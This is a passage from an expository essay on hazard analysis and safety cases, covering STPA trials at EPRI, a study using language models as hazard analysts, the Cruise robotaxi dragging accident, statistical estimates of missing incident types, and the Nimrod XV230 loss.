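Geddes gave the block diagram of the injection system to Thomas and another MIT researcher, Blandine Antoine. Within about three days they returned a list of ways the system could misbehave, which included the actual cause. Geddes told the committee that he was shocked. EPRI used only part of their list, because he stopped them once he saw the right answer.

Geddes also told the committee that two older methods would have missed the incident. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers work out what happens if each component fails. In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event and trace it down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. His reasoning is plausible, since the incident was caused by software correctly following a bad rule. But the transcript describes a blind trial only for STPA. EPRI's fault tree for the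 injection system stopped at the governor valve, where EPRI's guideline suggests that engineers may switch to another method. The cause was beyond the valve, in the software, so the tree as drawn could not have found it.

Leveson makes a stronger claim in her chapter of *An STPA Primer*, where she writes that experts applied every method, that the analysts did not know about the accident, and that only STPA found it. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* also describe a blind study of several methods. The transcript supports the claim about STPA but not the claim that the other methods had an equal chance of finding the accident. Leveson also has an interest in the result because she invented STPA and supervised Thomas's thesis.

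Even the part the transcript supports is a single trial. With a flat prior over STPA's success rate, one success in one attempt leaves a 5% chance that the true rate is below 22%. Geddes knew the cause and chose what went into the diagram, so the diagram may have directed attention to the relevant parts. It would also help to know how many items on the list were unrealistic, because a long enough list will include almost anything.

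The older methods did better in another of EPRI's examples. A plant had shut down after losing some of the pumps that circulate cooling water for its condenser. EPRI's fault tree showed that losing certain pairs of control components would stop too many pumps, despite the redundancy. The team then tried HAZOP, a method in which a group applies guide words such as "no" to each intended function. With help from a facilitator at Rolls-Royce, they found that a fault in the backplane, the board that connects the modules in a cabinet, could disable both communication modules at once. This fault had caused the shutdown. A technician replacing a failed module had dropped a screw, which shorted the backplane and disabled the other module.

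The team's own FMEA had not included a failed backplane, although its members had done such analyses for decades. Geddes said they could and should have included it. The team was also looking for a method that would find an incident it already knew about, so the trial was not blind.

EPRI drew a more modest conclusion than Leveson. According to its *Digital Systems Engineering Framework*, the research showed that STPA is effective at identifying unsafe control actions in digital systems, and that fault trees are effective at identifying random hardware failures. EPRI later developed HAZCADS, a method that uses both.

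### How far to trust a hazard analysis

The committee's members were unsure how much credit the method deserved. John Stetkar called STPA "nothing more than a truth table" and said a person still has to judge every row, and would lose interest long before the end of a large table. He also thought the incident was an easy test. Designers of diesel generators had learned fifty years earlier to bypass this kind of protection during a start, and whoever designed the injection system's software had lacked that experience. Dennis Bley liked how systematic the table was, but insisted that the analyst must understand the whole plant whatever the method.

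Thomas agreed that the judgement depends on the person, but replied that the table is only half of STPA and that it gives an analyst more guidance than a fault tree, where the analyst starts with an empty box and chooses between AND and OR. An earlier report with the same title as his thesis (Thomas, 2012) gives examples of what people leave out of those boxes. One fault tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system has a branch for an alert that never appears, but none for an alert that the air traffic controller fails to notice.

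Leveson lists several other comparisons and reports that STPA did better in every one. A team spent a year on the original FMEA of a blood gas analyser and found 75 hazardous scenarios, but missed the one that led US regulators to recall the device. One person using STPA found 175 in two weeks, including nine that led to the hazardous behaviour. A US missile defence system had already been through standard hazard analyses when two people spent three months applying STPA to it. They found so many flaws that deployment was delayed by six months.

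The missile case is more persuasive because someone delayed an expensive project because of the findings. The count of 175 against 75 means less, since it depends on how finely each analyst divided the scenarios. The STPA of the blood gas analyser also came after the recall, so hindsight may have helped.

The NRC later had its own staff try the method. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes seminars and workshops where 59 staff members learned the method and used it to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. According to the report, a small team of people with different backgrounds can get consistent results.

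The staff wrote one section of that report themselves, and it is more cautious. They point out that the quality of an analysis depends on the analyst's competence, which the NRC has no criteria for judging. They do not have a good understanding of what else affects the quality. They are most concerned about a safety system that has no backup of a different design and is approved largely on a claim that STPA has identified all the significant hazards. They mention the NRC's licensing of reactor operators as a possible model for qualifying analysts.

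No analyst could fully justify such a claim, Rebstock explains, because hazard analysis is a structured way to generate questions about a system, and nobody can guarantee that the questions are complete or the answers correct. He still expects the analysis to reveal problems that would otherwise stay hidden, and thinks it may be the only way to get adequate assurance for digital systems of any complexity. Statistical methods can estimate how many scenarios a search has missed, as in the robotaxi case below, but they do not identify the missing scenarios.

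An auditor who receives a catalogue based on STPA should therefore ask for the control structure and context tables as well as the final list of scenarios. The control structure shows which controllers and feedback paths the analysts considered, and the context tables show which variables they used. Both are much shorter than the list, and an omission in either removes whole groups of scenarios from it. The auditor also needs to know who did the analysis and whether anyone on the team had operated or maintained a similar system.

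### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA is laborious, so researchers have begun to give much of the work to language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that divides the work between a model and ordinary software. The model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. The software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and the four types of unsafe control action, so a controller with three commands gets 12 slots. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies.

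This prevents omissions caused by an analyst's boredom, but the slots can only be as complete as the control structure. If the control structure leaves out the maintenance crew, the analysis has no slots for anything the crew might do.

Tetteh and colleagues ran five companies' models on three systems: automatic emergency braking for cars, a medical infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. The average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 183 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Both models are now old, but a fourfold difference on the same systems, with the same instructions, suggests that the choice of model greatly affects how many actions are listed. A longer list is not necessarily better, because each extra command in the control structure adds four slots, and a model can lengthen its list by dividing the same system into more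 commands.

Another model, DeepSeek-V3, returned truncated answers for eight of its slots. The tool recorded them as "not applicable" and logged what had happened. An auditor should count such slots as unexamined, because nobody has judged whether they contain a hazard.

The system under analysis can itself be an AI, like the calendar agent in a later case. Tetteh and colleagues applied the tool to its own design and derived eight principles for governing such tools, for example that the tool must log every call to a model and record which version it used. They then measured how many of the eight a model would rediscover when it analysed the tool. They scored this automatically, counting a principle as covered if certain words appeared in the analysis.

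In an early run, the score rose to eight out of eight when the model received the fullest set of written principles as instructions. Tetteh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed random seed and a sampling temperature of zero, and the increase disappeared. A pair of models covered six of the eight with no principles in its instructions and three with the full set. Over three repeats, the average was 4.7 without principles and 3.0 with the full set, and the results without principles varied widely. Tetteh and colleagues reported the failed replication and concluded that the score does not measure how good the instructions are.

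The score distinguishes between kinds of system, since it was almost always zero for the braking system and higher for AI tools, whose analyses naturally mention logs and model versions. But one analysis of the braking system scored a point because it contained the phrase "failures were reported". A matched word shows only that a topic came up, as does a mark in a traceability matrix without a sufficiency argument.

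Comparing two models' lists is also difficult. The tool first matched entries by their identifiers and reported 100% disagreement, because the models had given different names to the same controllers. Matching by shared words helped, and comparing sentence meanings raised the match rate by a further 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry. An auditor who uses one model's list to look for gaps in another's would still need to read the unmatched entries, since many may describe scenarios that the other list words differently.

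A more informative test would withhold a real incident from the model, as EPRI did with Thomas and Antoine, and count how often the model identifies the incident and how many false leads it produces. The injection system would no longer be suitable, because the transcript explaining the answer is public and a model may have been trained on it.

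## A robotaxi accident and the scenarios no list contained

If nobody can guarantee that a hazard analysis is complete, an auditor needs to estimate how much a catalogue leaves out. Statisticians have methods for this, and a robotaxi accident in San Francisco is a concrete case for trying them.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and later released a redacted version of Exponent's report together with a law firm's inquiry into the company's dealings with regulators (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines from both documents and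 criticises their conclusions.

### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The empty taxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a woman began to cross there against the signal.

| Seconds from impact | Event | Taxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crosswalk | 5.5 |
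| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | She stops, blocked by oncoming traffic | 15 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 |
| 0 | The taxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | – |
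| 1.78 | The taxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, dragging her | Up to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers another stop | – |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest | 0 |

The taxi accelerated the whole time the woman was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. Koopman considers this acceleration inconsistent with California's rules on approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way, not whether they would hit each other.

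Exponent concluded that the taxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the taxi would have avoided her by braking 0.78 seconds before it hit her, because the Nissan's collision happened more than two seconds before that point. Exponent's conclusion is more convincing for human drivers, who typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and would then have needed about another second to stop.

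### Why the taxi moved again

Cruise had programmed its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition" after many kinds of collision, which usually meant pulling over out of traffic. Koopman notes that, despite the name, the term means only a stable stop, and the risk need not be minimal. Four steps led from the impact to the dragging:

1. The collision software had to decide which side of the taxi had been hit. It had four options: front, rear, left and right.
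2. It relied on the position of the nearest tracked object just before the impact. The taxi's own body hid most of the woman from its lidar (laser distance sensors), which could detect only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact.
3. A side impact called for a milder response than a frontal one, so the taxi prepared to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
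4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.

The taxi stood still for only a twentieth of a second. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already moving again. It stopped after 20 feet because the woman's body had caused a wheel to slip, which the software treated as a vehicle malfunction. Otherwise it could have kept going for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

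Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Recognising the object as a pedestrian would not have helped, since the software responded to every object that wasn't a vehicle as it would to a person. The problem was that none of the four options for her location meant "underneath".

Suppose Cruise had proved that *after hitting a person with its front, the taxi stays where it is*. According to the software's records, the taxi obeyed this property, because the impact was recorded on the side. The proof would have assumed that the software recorded the impact location correctly. RSS would not have helped with the dragging, because its rules assign responsibility for what a car does up to the impact.

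### Looking for the missing row

According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an accident "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the accident an "edge case". The full sequence, in which a second car throws someone across a lane, is hard to foresee.

The dangerous part is much easier to find. An analyst using STPA would look for contexts in which giving the command "pull over" is hazardous, such as when a person is touching the car or lying under it. A person could get there in many ways, by falling off a bicycle or slipping on a kerb, for example, and the analyst would not need to think of the Nissan.

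None of the published lists named here has a row for this scenario. NHTSA's 37 crash types describe what happens before the first impact. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes test scenarios with headings such as "cut-in", "parking" and "following a lead vehicle". No heading mentions a person under the vehicle, although one concerns objects that a car may safely roll over. A tester could still add the missing case under a broad heading. The regulation is still in force, and the European Commission's legal database has a consolidated version dated March 2026.

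UL 4600, the safety-case standard for automated vehicles, has a far longer list of things to consider. It runs to hundreds of pages and includes lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on a freshly paved road, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. A list that long may well lead a developer to ask about people under the car, but the developer still has to turn that question into a row in the catalogue and a formal property.

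Exponent's published report is heavily redacted, so Cruise's internal list may have had such a row. But the company's behaviour suggests it had no working protection. The day after the accident, its engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until the cars could better detect people underneath them. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the fleet's overall safety record.

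That record was too short to estimate the injury rate precisely. The accident was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise vehicle in just over five million miles. One event in five million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million miles.

Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had not told regulators about the dragging. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) said the software could make a vehicle pull over after colliding with a pedestrian low on the ground, and that the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary. The crash was one of two that IIHS, a road safety institute funded by insurers, describes as enough to reduce public confidence and shut down a self-driving programme.

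Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests a more general fix, in which a taxi that has hit a pedestrian stays still until a remote operator confirms that it can move. This would work even when the software has misjudged where the person is, if it has detected the crash and the operator can find the person. It would also leave more taxis blocking traffic, which had already brought Cruise heavy criticism.

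### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", covers accidents that happen without a malfunction. It addresses functional insufficiencies, meaning cases where a system works as designed but the design cannot cope with the situation. The table shows the standard's four classes of scenario, called areas, and what developers must do about the hazardous ones.

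| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2: evaluate the risk and reduce it |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3: find scenarios by testing and show that the remaining risk is low enough |

A scenario is hazardous for a particular system if it causes that system to behave hazardously, so the same scenario can be in different areas for different cars. For Cruise, a person under the car was apparently in area 3 before the accident and in area 2 the next day. A successful repair would move it to area 1.

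*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. The standard requires an explicit evaluation of known scenarios, but the argument about unknown scenarios must be based on statistical testing.

The SOTIF standard leaves much of the method to developers. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but does not give the number of hazardous scenarios or their probabilities. The standard also requires generated test scenarios to represent all the conditions in which the car is designed to drive. A simulator that ends every run at the first impact cannot meet that requirement for post-crash behaviour, however many runs it performs.

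*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a proposal by Kinalzyk for a loop that uses data to help choose further tests and covers both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies. Such a loop needs a rule for when to stop, and the estimates below can inform that rule.

### Estimating the missing types from 200 incidents

In this invented example, a robotaxi fleet has recorded 200 incidents over 10 million miles. Analysts sort them into 40 types. Twelve types have occurred once, six have occurred twice, and the rest more often.

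The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next incident will be of a new type. Let *n* be the number of incidents and *f*₁ the number of types seen exactly once. The estimate is

*f*₁/*n* = 12/200 = 6%.

This works because an incident picked at random from the 200 has no match among the other 199 only if it belongs to one of the 12 types seen once, which has a probability of 12 in 200. Comparing the next incident with the 200 already recorded is almost the same, so the probability that it is a new type is also about 12 in 200.

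Let *pᵢ* be the probability that an incident is of type *i*. The expected chance that the next incident is of a new type is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ over all types. The expected value of *f*₁/*n* is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is nearly the same when *n* is large. This estimate requires no assumption about how many types exist or how common each one is. With only 12 types seen once, it is rough, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 1% to 11%.

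The fleet has 20 incidents per million miles, so it should encounter about 1.2 new types of incident per million miles. This estimate is a better basis for the "other" row than the method Kaplan and Garrick proposed, which uses only the fact that nothing in that row has happened yet.

Anne Chao's estimator addresses a different quantity, the number of types that exist. If *f*₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice, the number still unseen is at least about

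*f*₁²/(2*f*₂) = 144/12 = 12,

which brings the total to at least about 52. The derivation is short. Suppose type *i* occurs λᵢ times on average in a record of this length, with incidents arriving independently. Then the expected numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice are

Σe^(−λᵢ), Σλᵢe^(−λᵢ) and ½Σλᵢ²e^(−λᵢ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the middle sum is at most the first sum times twice the last. Replacing the expected values with the observed counts gives Chao's bound.

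The bound is exact when all types are equally common. Otherwise the true number is higher, and it can be much higher. For example, a thousand further types, each with a chance of one in ten million per incident, would together be expected to produce only 0.02 of the 200 incidents. The record would almost certainly include none of them, though any of them could be a disaster.

### When rare types make up much of the risk

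Fixing every type of incident in the record works well only if the rare types together account for few incidents. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the distribution is heavy-tailed, with very many rare types together making up a large share of incidents, finding enough of them may cost more than any developer can afford.

Another invented fleet has 200 incidents in 10 million miles. Half come from ten common types, each occurring once per million miles. The other half come from a thousand rare types, each occurring once per 100 million miles. On average, the record will contain all ten common types and about 95 of the rare ones, about 90 of them seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate is then about 45%, compared with 6% for the first fleet.

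If engineers fix every type they have seen, the incident rate falls from 20 per million miles to about 9. After another 10 million miles and another round of perfect repairs, it falls only to 8.2. The second fleet has far more types left to discover than the first. An auditor can tell this from the number of types seen once, but not from the number of incidents, by which the two fleets would appear equally safe.

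Deaths are harder to study this way because they are rare. Koopman and Widen put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles, when robotaxi companies were each claiming one to three million miles.

### Comparing two teams' lists

Before a system has an operating record, an auditor can ask two teams to list its hazards separately and compare the results. Capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates the total from the overlap. If the teams list *a* and *b* hazards, with *m* on both lists, the estimated total is

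*ab*/*m*.

Suppose each team lists 50 hazards and 34 are on both lists. The second team found 34 of the first team's 50, or 68%. If it found the same share of all hazards, its 50 are 68% of a total of about 74. Together the teams listed 66, so about eight are missing.

This calculation assumes that a hazard on one team's list is no more likely than any other hazard to be on the second team's list. But some hazards are more obvious than others. Suppose the system has 100 hazards, half of them obvious and half obscure, and each team independently finds 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the obscure ones. On average, each team lists 40 obvious hazards and 10 obscure ones, and 32 obvious hazards and 2 obscure ones appear on both lists. The totals are the same as before, with 50 hazards on each list and 34 in common, but 34 hazards are now missing from both lists instead of eight.

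The two teams in this example never influenced each other. Teams with the same training, or language models trained on much the same text, are likely to miss even more of the same scenarios and produce an even lower estimate. Choosing people with different experience helps, but if one team knows only brakes and the other only software, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be too high.

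Matching the entries is another source of error. If differences in naming hide every match, as they first did for Tetteh and colleagues, *m* is zero and the formula gives no finite answer.

### Categories, reports and changing conditions

All these estimates depend on how analysts divide incidents into types. Two later incidents resemble the Cruise accident in different ways. In May 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles because it could lose track of a person lying right next to the car (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). In July 2026, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo robotaxi, according to Waymo's account in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle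 (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

If an analyst treats the three incidents as separate types, each type has occurred once and the Good–Turing estimate is 100%. If "robotaxi moves off with someone on the ground against it" is a type, it includes the Cruise and Zoox incidents, and the estimate falls to one in three. If all three incidents belong to the type "collision leaves a fallen person close to a robotaxi", the estimate is zero. Three hand-picked incidents are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the choice of types also affects the estimate from a record of 200. Analysts should define the types before counting, and make them narrow enough that each could plausibly be covered by a single property.

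The incident record may also be wrong. Koopman's timeline shows that Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Anyone classifying incidents from those reports would have counted an ordinary collision with a pedestrian, so the new type of incident would have been missing from the data even after it had occurred.

Even an accurate record covers only the conditions in which the fleet has driven. A new city or a software update can change which types of incident occur and how often. Koopman and Widen point out that cars sharing the same software can fail together. A power cut that disables traffic lights, an overloaded mobile network or a defective update could affect hundreds of cars at once, which undermines forecasts that treat failures as random and independent. The 200 incidents may then amount to far fewer than 200 independent observations.

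Past frequencies are even less useful for predicting deliberate attacks. An attacker who learns that a type of car pulls over after a side impact can set out to cause one. The chance of this depends on what the attacker wants and knows, and publishing the gap could suddenly raise it. A catastrophe that has never happened, and that might leave no fleet or company to learn from it, also contributes nothing to *f*₁ or *f*₂. For rows like these, auditors have to work backwards from the loss, with methods such as STPA or backward reachability, and justify the row by showing that a path to the loss exists.

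## The Nimrod safety case and the hazard it listed but did not resolve

Adding a missing hazard to a catalogue doesn't protect anyone unless someone then deals with it. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Its hazard log already listed the fire risk as H73, but engineers had left the entry unfinished, and officials had later marked it "Tolerable".

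### How H73 became "Tolerable"

The Nimrod entered RAF service in 1969. Its makers introduced the danger in three stages. They fitted a cross-feed duct carrying very hot air in about 1969, a cooling pack supplied by the same air in about 1979, and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. After that, fuel that overflowed during refuelling could run into a bay at the bottom of the fuselage and touch pipes at about 400 degrees.

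Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the government's inquiry, described the last flight in a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). He said the first warnings came within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling. (Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* gives eleven minutes.) The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic extinguisher. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode. Most of the wreckage later disappeared, so the cause had to be reconstructed. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow, with a leaking coupling the next most likely source.

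From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

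A hazard log, as the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* defines it, is a continually updated record of a system's hazards and accidents, and of how people are managing the risk from each one. It is a catalogue in which every row also has a status. Haddon-Cave published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how H73 got through:

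1. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. H73 was both.
2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were unresolved.
3. The project team signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ signed it off without having read any of them.
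4. The project team then judged the outstanding risks itself, and put H73 in the "Tolerable" category.

Since a hazard could be both open and unclassified, work on between 40% and 70% of the hazards was unfinished. Army Technology reported that the project team's leader later told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

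Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. This conclusion relies less on hindsight than such claims often do, because the engineers had already logged the hazard as H73. They also had a warning in November 2004, when the cooling pack's duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, while work on the safety case was still going on. A traceability matrix might not have exposed the problem, because H73 already had a verdict and its cell would have been filled in.

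### The argument as a tree

According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the argument in a safety case has to show that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain came to rely on safety cases after 1974, when a new law replaced detailed rules for each industry with general safety goals and operators had to show how they met them. Offshore oil operators have had to produce safety cases since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster, which killed 167 people.

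Many safety cases argue hazard by hazard. In simplified form, the argument for the Nimrod was a tree:

- Top claim: the Nimrod is acceptably safe to fly its missions.
  - Argument: consider every hazard in the log and show that each one is under control.
    - Claim: the log contains every serious hazard. (First weak step)
      - Evidence: the manufacturer's hazard analysis.
    - Claim: hazard H1 is tolerable, and so on for each hazard in turn.
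    - Claim: hazard H73, a fire at the hot-air duct, is tolerable. (Second weak step)
      - Evidence: an explosion in the bay is "improbable".

Let *C* mean that the list is complete and *Dᵢ* that engineers have discharged hazard *i*, meaning that they have shown its risk to be acceptable. The argument is then

*C* ∧ *D*₁ ∧ *D*₂ ∧ … ∧ *D*ₙ ⟹ the aircraft is acceptably safe.

A single false *Dᵢ* is enough to break it. If there are 100 hazards and each discharge independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is only 37%. So an auditor has good reason to check individual discharges, starting with the hazards that could destroy the aircraft, even when the list looks complete.

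### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but challenges the step from the evidence to the claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives two general examples, that engineers have not treated certain hazards and that personal bias has affected the case. Both apply to the Nimrod. More specific doubts are easier to act on:

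| Part of the tree | Doubt | Kind | What might have removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H73 is tolerable | The duct on XV227 ruptured in 2004 | Rebutting | Replacing the ducts, or moving them away from the fuel |
| An explosion in the bay is "improbable" | Nimrods had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s | Undermining | A count of leaks and overflows from maintenance records |
| The type has flown safely for 30 years, so it is safe | The aircraft were older, flew more, and had gained refuelling equipment partway through | Undercutting | An analysis of the aircraft as it was in 2004 |
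| The log is complete | The people who flew and maintained Nimrods had too little part in BAE's work | Undermining | A review of the log by aircrew and mechanics |

Haddon-Cave put the most blame on the assumption in the third row, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". Because those involved believed this, the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, built a method called eliminative argumentation on these three kinds of doubt. Engineers look for reasons to doubt a claim, and evidence raises their confidence in it only by eliminating one of those doubts. If they have identified *n* doubts and eliminated *i* of them, they write their confidence as *i*|*n*. The argument in the table starts at 0|4, and a proper count that found very few fuel leaks would raise it to 1|4. Engineers can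 also doubt that count, for instance because mechanics may not have recorded small leaks, so they extend the tree downwards until the remaining doubts are negligible.

The method would have suited the Nimrod, because an open hazard would have counted as an uneliminated doubt and stayed visible in the total. But the total, like the share of rows covered in a catalogue, depends on how many items the team thought to list. A team that thinks of three doubts and eliminates them all scores 3|3, while a more careful team might score 28|30. An auditor learns more from reading the two remaining doubts than from comparing the scores.

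### Assurance 2.0 and the case against the aircraft

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a more recent framework for building and reviewing safety cases. Its goal is confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that engineers search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and document each one with its answer, as they already do for hazards in a hazard log.

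The framework also covers how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim, which can be judged by comparing the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. The Nimrod's thirty years without this kind of fire were weak evidence that the fleet was safe. A safe fleet would almost certainly have such a record, but an unsafe fleet that lost an aircraft this way once every fifty years on average would still have a 55% chance of going thirty years without a loss. The record is therefore less than twice as likely for a safe fleet as for an unsafe one. Only about sixteen of those years came after the refuelling equipment became permanent, and the same unsafe fleet would have a 73% chance of a clean record over sixteen years.

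Assurance 2.0 also includes the counter-case, a complete argument for the opposite of the top claim. The top claim of a Nimrod counter-case would be that one of these aircraft will burn in flight. The argument needs three supporting claims: fuel can reach the bay, something in the bay is hot enough to ignite it, and the crew cannot put the fire out. A mechanic who knew the aircraft could have supported all three on a single page without first estimating a probability.

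*DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems for easier certification, observes that the Nimrod safety case drew attention away from a simple requirement, that fuel and ignition should never meet outside the combustion chamber. This requirement might be formalized as *fuel never touches a surface hot enough to ignite it, except in a combustion chamber*. H73 describes a sequence of events that violates this property. To close H73, engineers would have had to show that the sequence was impossible or record that the aircraft did not satisfy the property, and could not have simply rated the hazard "tolerable".

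### Fallacies in real safety cases

Reviewers can often find faulty reasoning by reading the argument alone, but they usually need knowledge of the system to question the evidence. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers independently read three published safety cases, and then compiled a list of 33 fallacies in eight categories for other reviewers to look for.

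| Safety case | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Different fallacies in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 (one later withdrawn) | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a single system | 10 | 8 | 14 |

In the first case, most of the problems came from one repeated inference in which the evidence did not support the claim. For example, the argument gave four premises for the claim that flight crew training was validly designed, but only one concerned validity. The other three established only that people had written specifications for the training.

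The reviewers' lists overlapped very little. In the third case, one reviewer found ten fallacies and the other found eight, with four in common. The capture–recapture formula therefore estimates a total of 10 × 8 / 4 = 20, six more than they found. A similar estimate for the first case would mean little, because reviewer A stopped marking repetitions of the bad inference. But outside that inference's category, A found ten fallacies and B found three, with none in common. The study was small and not designed to measure agreement, but its results are a good reason to use more than one reader.

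Three of the fallacies help explain the Nimrod case. The first, arguing from ignorance, affects the claim that the hazard list is complete. Greenwell and colleagues give the example of an argument that engineers have identified all credible hazards because there is no evidence of any others. This reasoning becomes acceptable if the engineers can show that they searched thoroughly enough and found no others.

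The claim that H73 is tolerable ignores available counter-evidence, which is another of the fallacies, since the rupture on XV227 was known. The remaining fallacy, fallacious composition, is inferring that a whole is safe because its parts are, without considering how they interact. The airspace argument treated each region separately and did not consider aircraft passing from one controller to the next. In the Nimrod, a small fuel overflow and a hot pipe might each look acceptable in its own row, but together they start a fire.

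Greenwell and colleagues left out wilful deception because they assumed that safety arguments do not contain it, and wishful thinking because they thought it very unlikely to appear explicitly. Both assumptions are reasonable for someone who has only the written argument, but the Nimrod case involved a deliberate failure to disclose open hazards and a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway. A reviewer could have found the open hazards in a few minutes by sorting the hazard log by status.

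### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Safety cases seem to encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in a way that supports what one already believes. This is because the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe and usually work for the organisation that wants to use it. Aerossurance reports that Haddon-Cave listed "self-fulfilling prophesies" among the faults of many Ministry of Defence safety cases, meaning that the writers tried to confirm that a system was safe when they should have been looking for risks.

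The Nimrod case is arguably poor evidence against the method. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) attributes part of the failure to the organisation that produced the case, and adds that industries develop safety cases so differently that it is hard to tell which features make systems safer. This is fair, but the same variation makes the benefits of safety cases hard to demonstrate.

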